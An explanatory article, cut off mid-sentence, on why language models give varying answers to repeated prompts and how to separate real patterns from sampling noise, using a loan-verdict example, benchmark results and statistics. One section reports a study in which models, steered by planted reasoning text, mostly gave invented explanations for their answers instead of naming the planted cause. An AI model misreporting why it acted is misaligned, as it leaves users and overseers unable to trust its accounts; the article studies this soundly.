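# What Repeated Behaviour Reveals About Reasoning Instability and Recurring Patterns in Language Models

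## What is a behavioural trace, and why study one without the model's internals?

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. When people type a question, they read the continuation as an answer. The same question can get different answers each time. For example, someone might describe a loan applicant with a steady income and one missed payment, ask whether the bank should lend, and get a recommendation to approve the loan, then get a recommendation to refuse it after entering the same words a minute later.

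A behavioural trace is a record of a model's outputs and actions over repeated runs, or over the turns of a conversation. A run is one complete execution of a model on a prompt or task, started afresh. The trace leaves out the reasoning internals, which here means the model's weights (the numbers set by training), its activations (the numbers the network computes while processing an input) and the reasoning text that many models write before they answer. For the loan question, the trace could be a spreadsheet of a hundred rows, each with a date, the exact prompt and a verdict.

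Anyone with an account can make such a record. What it can support depends on where a model's answers come from.

### How a model produces an answer

Models work in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network reads the text so far and computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. A formula turns the scores into probabilities, a random draw picks one token, the software adds that token to the text, and the calculation starts again on the longer text. If z_i is the score of token i, the usual formula for its probability is

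p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary and T is the temperature, the setting that controls how random the choice of each next word is.

Suppose the loan prompt asks for a one-word verdict, and at temperature 1 the model gives "approve" a probability of 70%, "refuse" 25% and "refer" (to a human officer) 5%. At temperature 0.5 the probabilities become about 88%, 11% and less than 1%, and at temperature 2 they become 54%, 32% and 14%. Temperature changes the gaps between the options but not their order. At temperature zero the model always takes the most likely token, so the verdict should be "approve" every time. However, Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, warned in its 2025 reference for developers that even at zero the results "will not be fully deterministic". That reference sets the default temperature at 1.0, while an explainer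 from the University of New Mexico gives 0.7 as the default in most applications.

One answer is therefore a single draw. If the model has a 70% chance of approving this applicant, a person who asks three times will see three approvals about a third of the time, and could easily conclude that the model has a settled view. A person who asks once and reads "refuse" makes a worse mistake if they conclude that the model refuses this applicant, because it usually approves.

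Reasoning text makes the draw longer. Armin Ronacher, a software developer, points out that reasoning traces "really are just text": the model writes them token by token into a scratchpad, by the same random process, and then writes its answer with the scratchpad in view. The chance of approval is then a sum over all the reasoning texts r that the model might have written:

P(approve) = Σ_r P(r) × P(approve | r)

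Suppose 70% of those texts focus on the steady income and almost always lead to approval, while the other 30% focus on the missed payment and almost always lead to refusal. In any single run, the final word is nearly certain once the text before it has been written. Almost all the uncertainty comes from the earlier draws, and it shows up only when someone compares many runs.

Researchers used to lower the temperature to limit this randomness, but several leading models no longer allow it. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove the temperature setting from any request that uses reasoning, and GPT-6 Astra has no option to turn reasoning off. Claude Sonnet 5 ignores the setting, according to OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*. Outside researchers therefore have to study these models with whatever randomness the provider has set.

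### Three levels of access

The lowest level of access is black-box access, where one can only send inputs and read outputs. This is enough to build a behavioural trace.

At the next level of access, the provider also returns the probabilities of the words, usually as logarithms. When the model gives a one-word loan verdict with no reasoning text, a single request returns the 70%, 25% and 5% that would otherwise take hundreds of runs to estimate. The probabilities help much less when the model reasons first, because the final word's probability then applies only to that particular reasoning text.

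Full access adds the weights, the activations and the reasoning text. With these, a researcher can look for the part of the network that responds to the missed payment, alter it, and see whether the verdict changes.

The labels for these levels vary between papers. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) uses "grey-box" for a middle level with word probabilities, some activations and the ability to train the model further, and its black-box level sometimes includes reasoning text. In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), which is about investigating incidents, grey-box access means access to the logs, prompts and tool records held by a business that deploys another company's model.

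An evaluator who sees only outputs can miss problems in the model. *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (2026) compared ordinary input-output tests for bias with a method that intervenes on activations, and the internal method often found substantial bias where the output tests showed little. Output tests are limited partly because, as *Expanding External Access* notes, sampling cannot efficiently cover the vast space of possible inputs, so the results depend on which prompts the evaluator thinks of trying. A hundred runs of one loan application are good evidence of how the model treats that application, but only weak evidence of how it treats others.

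### Why outsiders often see only the outputs

Most of the strongest models are closed-weight, meaning that users can reach them through the company's interface but cannot access the weights. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes black-box access as typical of most current third-party evaluations. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) reports that companies are also becoming less open about their data and model designs as more competitors enter the market.

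Reasoning text might have filled part of the gap, but at the end of 2026 none of the three main American providers returns it in raw form from its hosted models. Anthropic returns a summary written by a different model from the one that did the reasoning, according to its developer guide, *Thinking*. Its recent models return no reasoning text by default, and a request to put the reasoning in the answer instead may be refused. OpenAI and Google, for Gemini, offer optional summaries and withhold the raw tokens. Summaries are hard to use in a study of repeated runs, since two can differ because the reasoning differed or because the summarising model worded the same reasoning differently.

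Anthropic's stated motive for encrypting the reasoning is commercial and partly about safety. The company explains in its help page *Preserved thinking* that it wants to prevent distillation, which means training another model on a strong model's output without permission. It argues that models built this way can inherit the strong model's abilities without its safeguards.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download, are the exception. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains how to return the raw reasoning when running the company's open-weight gpt-oss models, and says its hosted models will not offer this for now. Researchers who need reasoning text or activations therefore work mostly on open models, and they have to argue case by case that their findings carry over to closed ones.

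### Would visible reasoning text settle the matter?

If every provider published the raw text, a reader could find a sentence about the missed payment in the loan run and conclude that the missed payment decided the case. That conclusion assumes that the text affects the answer at all, and that the text, or the model's later explanation, is accurate about what made the difference.

Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, tested the first assumption and part of the second with a method they call thought injection. They wrote 50 requests for lists, such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century, and kept only those where one item appeared almost every time, as Einstein did for the scientists. They then began the model's reasoning text with a first-person instruction to omit that item and let the model continue. Some instructions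 gave an extreme reason (avoid Einstein because he is human and I hate humans), and others gave a plausible one (avoid Einstein because propagandists have misused his name). Afterwards, the researchers asked the model why it had not mentioned the item.

The study used three open-weight models at temperature 0.4, with 100 runs per request in each condition. This produced 15,000 runs without a hint, 30,000 with one, and 30,000 follow-up answers.

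| Model | Item in list, no hint | Item in list, extreme hint | Item in list, plausible hint | Extreme hint acknowledged | Plausible hint acknowledged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.7% | 26.4% | 43.6% | 5.1% | 35.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 99.8% | 8.1% | 7.1% | 17.9% | 70.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 99.6% | 7.8% | 13.9% | 1.0% | 14.2% |

So the text strongly affects the answer, but the models were poor at explaining its influence. Averaged over the three models, 92% of the follow-up answers about extreme hints did not acknowledge the planted reason. Many gave another reason instead, such as that the list favoured scientists who did most of their work in the 20th century or aimed for a diversity of fields.

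The figure of over 90% is an average for the extreme hints, and Qwen3-235B acknowledged most of the plausible ones. An answer counted as an acknowledgement only if it restated the planted reason and presented it as the model's own, so Hao and colleagues treat their acknowledgement rates as lower bounds. They also asked the follow-up question in every run with a hint, including runs where the item had stayed in the list and there was no omission to explain. If every acknowledgement came from a run where the item was missing, and only those runs were counted, DeepSeek-R1's rate for plausible hints would rise from 35% to about 63%. The average for extreme hints would rise only from 8% to about 9%, so the main result still holds.

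Hao and colleagues write that the models "conceal" the influence, but the counts can't show this, because a model that merely makes up a plausible reason whenever asked would produce the same numbers. They do report some internal evidence from one small model, Qwen3-8B, whose activations during the invented explanations correlated with a direction associated with sycophancy, though the strongest correlation they report is 0.56. The setting is also artificial, since the models would probably not have written such sentences unprompted and all the requests were for lists.

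So in the loan example, published reasoning text would be useful because it probably influences the verdict, but it would not be a full account. Hao and colleagues review earlier experiments in which a biased prompt changed a model's answer while the reasoning text never mentioned the bias. Asking the model afterwards why it refused seems even less reliable. A more direct check is to delete the missed payment from the application, run it another hundred times and count the refusals. That needs only black-box access, but it is harder to know whether any number of runs can identify the process behind the verdicts.

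### Instability, patterns and four comparisons

Reasoning instability means that a model's conclusions change when nothing relevant to the question has changed. If a model refuses the same application in 30 of 100 runs and approves it in the other 70, its conclusion is unstable. Using the word "reasoning" here does not imply any particular view of what happens inside the network.

A recurring pattern is a regularity in behaviour that appears across new runs and new items more often than a stated chance model predicts. Suppose a model refuses self-employed applicants more often than salaried ones with the same income and history. The chance model is that type of employment makes no difference. If the gap appears again in a new batch of invented applicants, and is larger than the chance model predicts, it is a recurring pattern. Some patterns are only habits of wording. For example, OpenAI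 warns developers that GPT-6 Astra "may use recurring phrases across sessions".

A model can be unstable and still show a pattern, just as a loaded coin can land on either side but lands on one more often. Stability alone doesn't make a model good, since a model that rejects every applicant, qualified or not, is perfectly stable.

To find either, researchers compare answers, and what they allow to vary between runs matters a great deal. The simplest comparison repeats an identical prompt in fresh runs. Google describes its Gemini interface as stateless, with each request independent of the last, so a hundred loan requests sent through it are a hundred separate runs. Differences among the answers are mostly sampling noise, which comes from the random choice of words and would average out over many runs.

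Comparing equivalent wordings tests whether the verdict depends on the facts or on how they are presented. A researcher might list the missed payment before the income instead of after it, or ask whether the bank should refuse rather than whether it should approve. Someone has to judge whether the wordings are equivalent, and people can disagree. Each wording also needs many runs, because with only one run each, a researcher can't tell an effect of the wording from random variation between runs.

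Turns of one conversation are different again, because everything said earlier becomes part of the input. If the model approves the loan, the user replies "Are you sure?", and the model then refuses, it gave its second verdict in response to a longer text than its first. Some of that text may be invisible. Since GPT-5.6, OpenAI's models by default also receive their own hidden reasoning from earlier turns, so two conversations with the same visible text can have different inputs. The obvious experiment is to change one earlier message and see whether the later verdict changes, but providers have made this harder. On Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's interface returns an error if anyone edits the messages before a block of reasoning, unless the developer agrees to drop the block, in which case the model answers without it.

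To compare behaviour between dates, researchers give the same prompt to nominally the same model weeks or months apart. The provider may have changed something in the meantime. Cohere, which sells access to its models, lets developers fix the random seed so that the same request returns the same output, but warns that "under-the-hood updates" may undo this. Researchers call a change in behaviour over weeks or months "drift", and use the same word for a change over the turns of a conversation.

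The variation between identical runs is the baseline for the other three comparisons. If the model approves the loan in 14 of 20 runs in March and in 11 of 20 in September, the drop does not show that the model has become stricter, because two batches of 20 from an unchanged model would often differ by that much.

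## How much do answers vary when the same question is repeated, and why?

How much a model's answers to the same prompt vary depends partly on the measure used. The same hundred answers can make a model look almost perfect on one measure and unreliable on another.

### How to measure the variation

The agreement rate is the chance that two runs, picked at random, give the same answer. If n runs of a prompt include n_a runs with answer a, then

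agreement rate = Σ_a n_a(n_a − 1) / [n(n − 1)]

With many runs, the agreement rate approaches Σ_a p_a², where p_a is the probability of answer a. The model that approves the loan with probability 70%, refuses it with 25% and refers it with 5% has an agreement rate of 0.49 + 0.0625 + 0.0025, or about 56%. A stricter measure is the chance that all the runs agree, which is under 3% for ten runs of this loan prompt.

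An agreement rate needs no answer key, so it works for loan verdicts and other judgements where nobody knows the right answer. Where a right answer exists, researchers often report pass@k, the chance that at least one of k runs is right, or pass^k, the chance that all k are right. If a single run is right with probability p and the runs are independent,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

| Success per run | pass@4 | pass^4 | pass^16 |
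|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 99.2% | 24.0% | 0.3% |
| 90% | 99.99% | 65.6% | 18.5% |
| 97% | over 99.99% | 88.5% | 61.4% |
| 99% | over 99.99% | 96.1% | 85.1% |

If runs are independent, a model that succeeds 97% of the time gets four in a row right about 89% of the time, and sixteen in a row only 61% of the time. A programmer who can test four attempts and keep one that works needs only a high pass@4, but a bank that acts on every verdict needs a high pass^k. *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026) makes a similar point about tasks with many steps, where a model that succeeds 96 to 98% of the time on one try can still fail more often than not. If every step has to succeed and the steps fail independently, a 97% model has a slightly less than 50% chance of completing a 23-step task.

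To estimate pass^k, researchers usually collect more than k runs and calculate what fraction of the possible groups of k are entirely right. If c of n runs are right, the estimate is C(c, k) / C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. For example, if five of six runs are right, 5 of the 15 possible groups of four contain no mistake, so the one wrong run lowers the estimate of pass^4 from 1 to one third.

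A model's pass^k on a test is the average over all the questions, so it depends on how the failures are spread. If a model has a 97% chance of getting each of 100 questions right, its pass^16 is 61%. A second model that always gets 97 of the questions right and always gets the other three wrong also scores 97% on a single try, but its pass^16 is still 97%. Its results don't vary, and the three questions it fails are ones it can't do. A low pass^k can therefore come from inconsistency or from consistent failure.

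The spread of scores describes whole runs of a test. Someone runs all the questions, computes the total, repeats this, say, 30 times, and takes the standard deviation of the 30 totals. If question i has success probability p_i and the N questions are independent, that standard deviation is

√[Σ_i p_i(1 − p_i)] / N

If a model has a 70% chance of answering each of 100 questions correctly, and its answers are independent, the standard deviation of its score across repeated runs is 4.6 percentage points. With 1,000 such questions it falls to 1.4 points, although each answer is still as likely to change between runs. The score can stay steady while many answers change, because the model fails different questions in each run and the changes largely cancel out.

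### Easy questions, asked sixteen times

Google DeepMind applied pass^k to very easy questions in a test it released on November 24, 2026, described in *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026). The test has 544 prompts in 136 families of four. Each family has a seed question and three variants, which change the wording, objects or layout but keep the logic the same. One prompt asks how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Another shows a neon sign and asks for the colour of the third letter of each word.

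According to *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026), the main score, family pass^4, gives a model credit for a family of four prompts only if it answers each prompt correctly in all four attempts, for 16 correct answers in total. The researchers sampled each prompt six times and gave the models no system prompt (standing instructions that come before the question), web search or ability to run code.

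Of the 18 models tested, the best five answered 96 to 98% of prompts correctly on a single try but averaged 85.8% on family pass^4, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. The weakest model scored 18.6%.

A fall from 97% to 86% is weaker evidence of erratic behaviour than it seems, because independent failures would produce a larger one. At 97% accuracy, sixteen independent answers would all be right only 61% of the time (52% at 96% accuracy and 72% at 98%). The best models did much better than that. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, the top scorer, was right on 97.8% of single tries. If its failures were independent, it would have got all sixteen answers right in about 70% of the families, but it did so in 92.4%.

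So the failures must cluster. At 97.8% accuracy, a model makes an average of 0.35 mistakes per 16 answers. If all of those mistakes fall in the 7.6% of families where Astra did not get all 16 answers right, each of those families contains an average of about 4.6 wrong answers. If failures were independent, families with at least one mistake would average about 1.2.

Four or five wrong answers is roughly what one would see if a single prompt in the family failed every time. A model with no variation between runs that got the same 97.8% of prompts right every time, with the failing prompts scattered at random over the families, would get every prompt right in 0.978^4, or 91.5%, of families. That is very close to Astra's score, so the headline result is compatible with a lot of run-to-run variation on a few prompts, or with almost none.

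Kelly and colleagues lean towards inconsistency. They point out that the top five models reach 100% on a companion measure, family pass@4. If that measure required a model to solve each of the four prompts at least once, the result would mean that the models have the ability but don't always use it. Faisal describes the measure more loosely, as solving a family at least once. On that reading, a model could fail one variant every time and still get credit for the family by solving another. A cleaner test is pass^4 for single prompts, which Kelly and colleagues also define. A model with 97% success on one try would score 97% on pass^4 if each prompt had a fixed outcome, and about 89% if every try on every prompt failed independently at the same rate.

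#### How the questions got in

The researchers kept a seed prompt only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries, so these questions are not a random sample of easy questions. They selected the prompts in May and June 2026, using OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the Pro and Flash-Lite versions of Google's Gemini 3.1, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Reviewers also had to agree that the task was simple and relatable, and that it was shocking to see a leading model fail it.

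This rule makes the exam useful for finding weaknesses, but a 3% error rate on it is a poor estimate of how often the same models fail on easy questions in general. The general rate is almost certainly lower, because the rule excluded questions that no model failed.

The rule also let in some questions by chance. Five models with four tries each produce 20 answers. If every model had a 99% chance of getting a question right on each try, there would still be an 18% chance of at least one mistake among the 20, and the question would qualify. These questions will look easier when retested. Others qualified because a model fails them regularly. This mixture of many questions that models hardly ever fail and a few that they often fail probably contributes to the bunching.

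The choice of panel could also affect the ranking. The panel had two models from Google, two from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, so a question that only Claude models fail had more chances to be included than one that only GPT models fail. If newer models share some weaknesses with older ones from the same company, this would slightly favour OpenAI, whose Astra came first. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 73.7%. The effect may be small, and it can't explain the comparison with independent failures, because that comparison uses the same prompts on both sides.

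At least three of four human raters answered each "easy" seed question correctly, but the raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt, below the best models. They presumably make mistakes on counting and colour lists, as the models do. Nobody asked the raters the same question four times, so there is no human score for the measure on which the models look worst.

Reasoning errors also probably do not explain most of these failures. Kelly and colleagues attribute 73% of wrong answers to errors in visual perception, mainly misjudged positions and directions (31%) and miscounted objects (23%). If a model misreads the neon sign but lists the colours correctly according to that misreading, the instability is in how it reads the picture. From outputs alone, "green; yellow; white; blue; red" could come from misreading the picture or from an error in a later step, though a variant that gives the colours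 in words would help to separate the two.

### Thirty runs of the same system

Humanity's First Exam combines repeated runs with changed wording. *ReasonBENCH* (Potatmitis, Ramani and colleagues, 2025) kept the wording fixed and ran each configuration 30 times. Its six tasks were arithmetic puzzles, programming, questions that require several facts, expert-level exam questions, science problems and sonnet writing.

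One half of the study tested 12 models with the same direct prompts. The other half tested ten strategies, or procedures for calling a model, on one small model, GPT-4.1 Nano. The simplest strategy asks for an answer directly. Self-consistency samples several lines of reasoning and picks the most common answer. ReAct alternates between reasoning and actions such as looking something up. Fleet of Agents runs many attempts in parallel and shifts effort towards the promising ones.

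The best-known result is that the highest-performing strategy wins only 77% of runs against its nearest competitor. This figure comes from a single comparison, ReAct against Fleet of Agents on HotpotQA, a task whose questions need facts from more than one article, and is not an average over the ten strategies. In the corresponding comparison of models on the same task, o4-mini against Claude Haiku 4.5, the win rate was 88%.

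Still, the 77% win rate illustrates how unreliable a single-run comparison can be. Someone who runs each strategy once and picks the higher score will choose the worse one nearly a quarter of the time. If both sets of scores are roughly bell-shaped and equally wide, a 77% win rate means that the averages are about one standard deviation apart, and averaging ten runs of each strategy reduces the error rate to about 1%.

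Potatmitis and colleagues also compared run-to-run noise across models and strategies, after putting each benchmark's scores on a common scale. Among the models, Gemini 3 Flash had the highest average score and the least noise, at 0.58, while Qwen3-235B had the most noise, at 3.94. Among the strategies, self-consistency was by far the noisiest, at 8.11, which is surprising because voting is supposed to average noise away. Fleet of Agents was the least noisy, at 1.20, followed by a breadth-first search through a tree of partial solutions. Potatmitis and colleagues write that search-based procedures amplify noise, but their table doesn't fit this well, because both of these methods were less noisy than the direct prompt.

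#### The unexplained quarter

Potamitis and colleagues' other main result is a breakdown of the variance in scores on individual questions. They attributed as much of it as possible to known factors, in a fixed order: the benchmark and the system, the combination of the two, the difficulty of the question, the fit between system and question, the run, and the number of tokens used. These factors accounted for 75.2% of the variance between strategies and 73.3% of the variance between models.

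The abstract attributes these three quarters to benchmark, system and item structure. This slightly overstates their share, because the totals also include the run and the token count. Without those two, the shares are 68.3% and 71.9%.

The run itself explained only 1.2% of the variance for strategies and 0.6% for models, but these small figures don't show that answers are stable, because the run term only detects whether a whole run went well or badly. If run 17 gets question 4 right and question 9 wrong, and run 18 does the opposite, their totals are equal and the run term misses the difference, even though both answers changed.

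Those changes end up in the unexplained part. Once the analysis has accounted for each system's average performance on each question, almost the only variation left is between runs of the same system on the same question. So the unexplained quarter is probably mostly the instability that the benchmark was built to study. It would include random word choice, server effects, random steps in the strategy and inconsistent marking, mixed together.

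A quarter of the variance is a moderate amount of instability. On a test marked right or wrong, where half of all answers are right, the total variance is 0.25, and a quarter of that is 0.0625. This would arise if the model had a 50% chance of success on one question in four and fixed outcomes on the rest, or if it had a 93% chance on half the questions and a 7% chance on the others. In both cases, two runs would get the same mark on a question 87.5% of the time. A breakdown within individual questions would distinguish the two cases, but Potatmitis and colleagues leave that to future work.

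All twelve models are weaker than the leading models at the end of 2026, and the strategy results come from only one small model. The percentages probably don't apply to current systems, but such percentages would still hide changes from run to run.

### Random word choice

The most obvious cause of variation is the random draw of each word. How much variation this causes depends on the temperature as well as the model. In the loan example, the agreement rate is 79% at temperature 0.5, 56% at temperature 1 and 41% at temperature 2, even though the network's scores are the same each time. Comparing two models' agreement rates makes little sense unless the settings match, which is hard to arrange now that several providers fix the temperature themselves.

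This variation counts as reasoning instability if it changes the conclusion, as when one run approves the loan and another refuses it, but not if it changes only the wording. Even when the conclusions differ, saying that the model changed its mind would be misleading, because its probabilities were the same in both runs. Its approval rate for this applicant is stable at 70%.

Potatmitis and colleagues conclude that random word choice can't be the main reason scores vary between runs. Setting the temperature to zero should remove that randomness entirely. They tested three strategies on three benchmarks at temperatures of 0, 0.35 and 0.7. The scores at zero were about as spread out as those at 0.7, and in several cases more so.

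The experiment shows that the variation persists without random word choice, but not that word choice contributes nothing at temperature 0.7. One changed word can send a long answer in a completely different direction, so a tiny disturbance at temperature zero can eventually produce as much variation as thousands of random draws. If either cause alone is enough to produce the full variation, removing the other may not reduce it. Some strategies also include random choices that the temperature setting doesn't affect.

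The researchers also raised the reasoning effort on three models, with ten runs per setting. Token counts rose steadily, but neither quality nor consistency improved reliably. Kelly and colleagues found gains from extra reasoning on text and symbolic questions, and far smaller gains on images. The results may differ simply because the models were different and one set of questions was much easier.

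### Arithmetic on a busy server

Answers can vary even at temperature zero. In 2024, Atil and colleagues ran five models ten times each on eight tasks, with settings that should have made the output deterministic, and found that accuracy differed between runs by up to 15%. The models they tested are now old, and their work does more to show that the variation exists than to explain it.

The explanation begins with rounding. Computers store most numbers with a limited number of digits. With three digits, 1,230 + 23.4 is rounded to 1,250. Because of this rounding, the order of additions can affect the result. On an ordinary computer, (0.1 + 10^20) − 10^20 gives 0 because the 0.1 is lost in the first addition, whereas 0.1 + (10^20 − 10^20) gives 0.1. A language model adds many numbers for each token, so a different order can slightly change the scores.

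*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 post from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, argues that many engineers were mostly wrong to assume that the order varied because nobody can predict which of the many cores working at once in a graphics processor will finish first. The operations that a language model needs to produce text almost never depend on which core finishes first. Multiplying the same two large matrices 1,000 times on such a processor gave exactly the same result every time.

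The order in which numbers are added depends on how many requests the server handles together. To save time, a server groups several users' requests into a batch. With a large batch, each core can add up one request's numbers alone. With a small batch, some cores would sit idle, so the software splits a single sum between several cores and combines the parts at the end. The two methods are mathematically equivalent but round differently, so one person's scores can change in the last digits because other people happened to send requests at the same moment. The server is deterministic in that the same set of requests always produces the same outputs, but no user knows or controls what the others are sending.

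Rounding can change a word only when the two leading candidates are nearly tied. If it shifts the difference between their scores by 0.01, it can reverse their order only if their probabilities are closer than about 50.25% to 49.75%. It would not change a one-word loan verdict with 70% for "approve" and 25% for "refuse", because those scores differ by about 1.03. But a model that first writes a thousand tokens of reasoning reaches many points where two words are almost equally likely, and a single reversal changes the context for every later word. Long answers are therefore more likely to vary than short ones, even at temperature zero.

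Thinking Machines Lab measured the effect by asking an open-weight model, Qwen3-235B, to talk about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero. The runs produced 80 different texts, all identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 runs began to give Feynman's birthplace as Queens, New York, and the other eight as New York City. When the company replaced the standard routines with ones that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 texts were identical, though the runs were slower.

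LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports the same kind of variation in SGLang, a widely used program for running open models. It lists changing batches and a cache that reuses earlier calculations among the causes. With a deterministic mode switched on, two training runs of Qwen3-8B produced identical curves. Closed models may have other sources of variation. Potatmitis and colleagues mention mixture-of-experts routing, in which a model sends each token to a few of its many sub-networks. When sub-networks are nearly tied, the choice between them could change from run to run.

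*The Hidden Math Bug That Makes AI Unpredictable*, a commentary on the Thinking Machines work, concludes that a model that gives a different answer is not thinking differently and is "just adding numbers in a different order". That seems fair for the first difference between the Feynman texts, because Queens is part of New York City and both statements are true. Measuring agreement by wording would count this as a disagreement, but measuring it by facts would not.

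Rounding is a less convincing explanation when the conclusion changes. It explains why two runs separated at a particular word, but not why one led to "approve" and the other to "refuse". If the model's verdict followed firmly from the application, both runs would reach the same verdict however their reasoning began. Rounding has nothing to do with reasoning, but sensitivity to such small differences is a property of the model, and it is reasonable to count it as instability.

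Deterministic software can therefore make a model look more stable than it is. With fixed arithmetic and temperature zero, repeated runs of the loan prompt would agree 100% of the time, even if the verdict depended on a near-tie in the fourth sentence of the reasoning. Changing a comma in the application could still reverse that verdict. Exact repetition is very useful for finding bugs and checking someone else's experiment, but to learn how stable a model's conclusion is, a researcher has to sample at random or change the wording.

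### The grader

The last cause is the grading, which happens outside the model. Most studies use a program that looks for the final answer, a second language model, or a person to grade each response. If the grader is inconsistent, the scores will vary even when the answers don't.

Strict measures magnify marking errors. If a model is always right but the grader wrongly rejects 1% of its answers at random, its pass^16 will be 85%, about the same as the average of the top five in Humanity's First Exam. Random marking errors are unlikely to be the main explanation there, because they would usually spoil only one answer in a family, and Astra failed four or five. A wrong or ambiguous answer key would better explain why the failures cluster, since it would fail every attempt at the same prompt. That is less likely for the seed questions, because at least three in four people gave the expected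 answer in the human check.

Potatmitis and colleagues used OpenAI's o3-mini to mark answers to the expert-level exam in their set, and they acknowledge that some of the noise they attribute to the reasoning systems may have come from this judge. When they improved the instructions on answer format and the program that extracts the answers, average scores rose for every strategy, but the intervals around them stayed about as wide. Here, the faulty extraction had been lowering scores fairly consistently, without adding much variation.

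Another experiment in the same study examined how search strategies score their own partial solutions to decide which to pursue. In the Game of 24, where the player has to make 24 from four numbers, a program can calculate whether a partial solution can still succeed. Replacing the usual rough scoring with this exact check raised average performance and made the runs more alike. Errors in the internal scoring are part of the system's instability because they change the search's direction and its conclusions, whereas an external grader's errors change only the recorded result.

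The external grader is the easiest cause to check. A researcher who saves the complete outputs can grade the same answers twice without rerunning the original model, and any difference between the two sets of marks comes from the grader. If a study keeps only the marks, nobody can make this check afterwards, and readers may mistake inconsistent grading for instability in the model's reasoning.

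## How can a pattern be told from sampling noise?

To check whether a model refuses self-employed loan applicants more often than salaried ones with the same finances, a researcher first states the pattern, describes what the data would look like without it, and fixes the number of runs. The researcher then measures how much identical runs differ, tests the difference in refusal rates between the two groups, and repeats the study on new applications. The order matters because anyone who has already seen the answers can nearly always find some regularity in them.

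### The pattern and its null model

The claim "the model is odd about self-employed people" is too vague to test. Data could show it to be false if it specified a change, a measure and a direction, as in "changing 'salaried' to 'self-employed' raises the refusal rate".

A null model describes what the data would look like by chance, without the pattern. The p-value is the probability, under the null model, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed. By convention, researchers call a result significant if the p-value is below 5%.

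The simplest null model is that both versions of the application have the same chance of refusal. But changing the type of employment also changes the wording, and a language model may react to almost any change of wording. A researcher who rejects the simple null model could therefore wrongly attribute the difference in refusals to the type of employment.

In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and the model changed 14.9% of its answers. When they reworded a sentence and left the gender alone, it changed 14.1%. The difference could easily be due to chance, so they recommend comparing an edit's effect with that of paraphrases that change about as many tokens. They used this baseline to reanalyse an earlier study that had reported that medical advice depended on patients' gender and writing style, and only 5 of 120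 tests were significant. At an uncorrected 5% threshold, chance alone would produce about six.

Equal rates of change don't prove that gender has no effect, because they don't show the direction of the changes. Suppose that, out of 100 verdicts, "self-employed" turns 14 approvals into refusals, while a paraphrase turns seven approvals into refusals and seven refusals into approvals. Both edits change 14% of the verdicts, but only the first makes the model stricter. Yang and colleagues also tested direction and found a clear gender bias when models guessed people's occupations from short biographies.

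The right null model depends on the claim. Comparing responses to an edited prompt with reruns of the original shows whether the edit had any effect, and comparing them with responses to paraphrases shows whether the effect was larger than that of ordinary rewording. Claims about choices between options need a different null model, in which someone with fixed preferences sometimes picks a less preferred option by mistake.

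### How many runs are enough?

If 7 of 10 runs give the same verdict, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to 89%. If 70 of 100 do, the range is about 60% to 78%. These are 95% confidence intervals, which means that about 95% of intervals built this way contain the true rate. They come from Wilson's formula, where p̂ is the observed share, n is the number of runs and z is 1.96:

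[p̂ + z²/(2n) ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n)

The better-known formula for a confidence interval, p̂ ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), works badly in small samples. After ten approvals in ten runs, it gives an interval from 100% to 100%, as if no refusal were possible, while Wilson's formula gives 72% to 100%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) compared several methods on small tests and found that Wilson's did well where the better-known formula was unreliable.

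Comparing two rates takes many more runs. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in refusals from 25% to 35%, a researcher needs about 330 runs of each version of the application. Fixing this number in advance is important because testing after each of five equal batches, and stopping at the first significant result, raises the chance of a false alarm from 5% to about 14%.

A small pilot study can help to set the number. Żatuchin (2026), in *The Dice Roll Method*, gives a rule for audits of the brands that models recommend:

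n = 4 × (variance between identical runs) / (variance between prompts)

The target is a reliability of 0.8, meaning that 80% of the variance in the prompts' averages reflects real differences between prompts. For 250 different questions, one or two runs each were enough. For five versions of a single question about gifts, five runs per version gave a reliability of only 0.27. Taken at face value, that implies about 54 runs per version, but the confidence interval for the reliability included zero, so the pilot couldn't establish how many are needed. An earlier version of the paper recommended the same numbers of runs for every study, but Żatuchin, whose company sells a product based on the method, withdrew them because they came from synthetic data.

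Repeating the same questions is no substitute for testing more questions. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) points out that if researchers treat repeated answers to the same questions as independent, they can make the p-value as small as they like by adding repeats, even if every repeat gives exactly the same result.

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) distinguishes prediction noise, which comes from different answers to the same question, from data noise, which comes from the choice of questions. Comparing two versions of the same application removes much of the data noise, because a weak application is weak in both versions. Wang's example is a test of 164 programming problems on which models score about 50%. If the analysis ignores which problems each model solved, two models must differ by about 11 percentage points to be told apart. Matching their results problem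 by problem and averaging over several runs reduces this to between 2 and 4 points.

### Why turns count for less than fresh runs

If a researcher collects 200 verdicts by pasting applications into one chat, one after another, each verdict becomes part of the input for the next, so a model that starts out strict may stay strict. Feeding answers back in can even create false patterns, a known risk in studies of models' prior assumptions.

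Let ρ be the correlation between neighbouring turns, and suppose that it fades by the same factor with each further turn. The average over n turns is then only as precise as an average over

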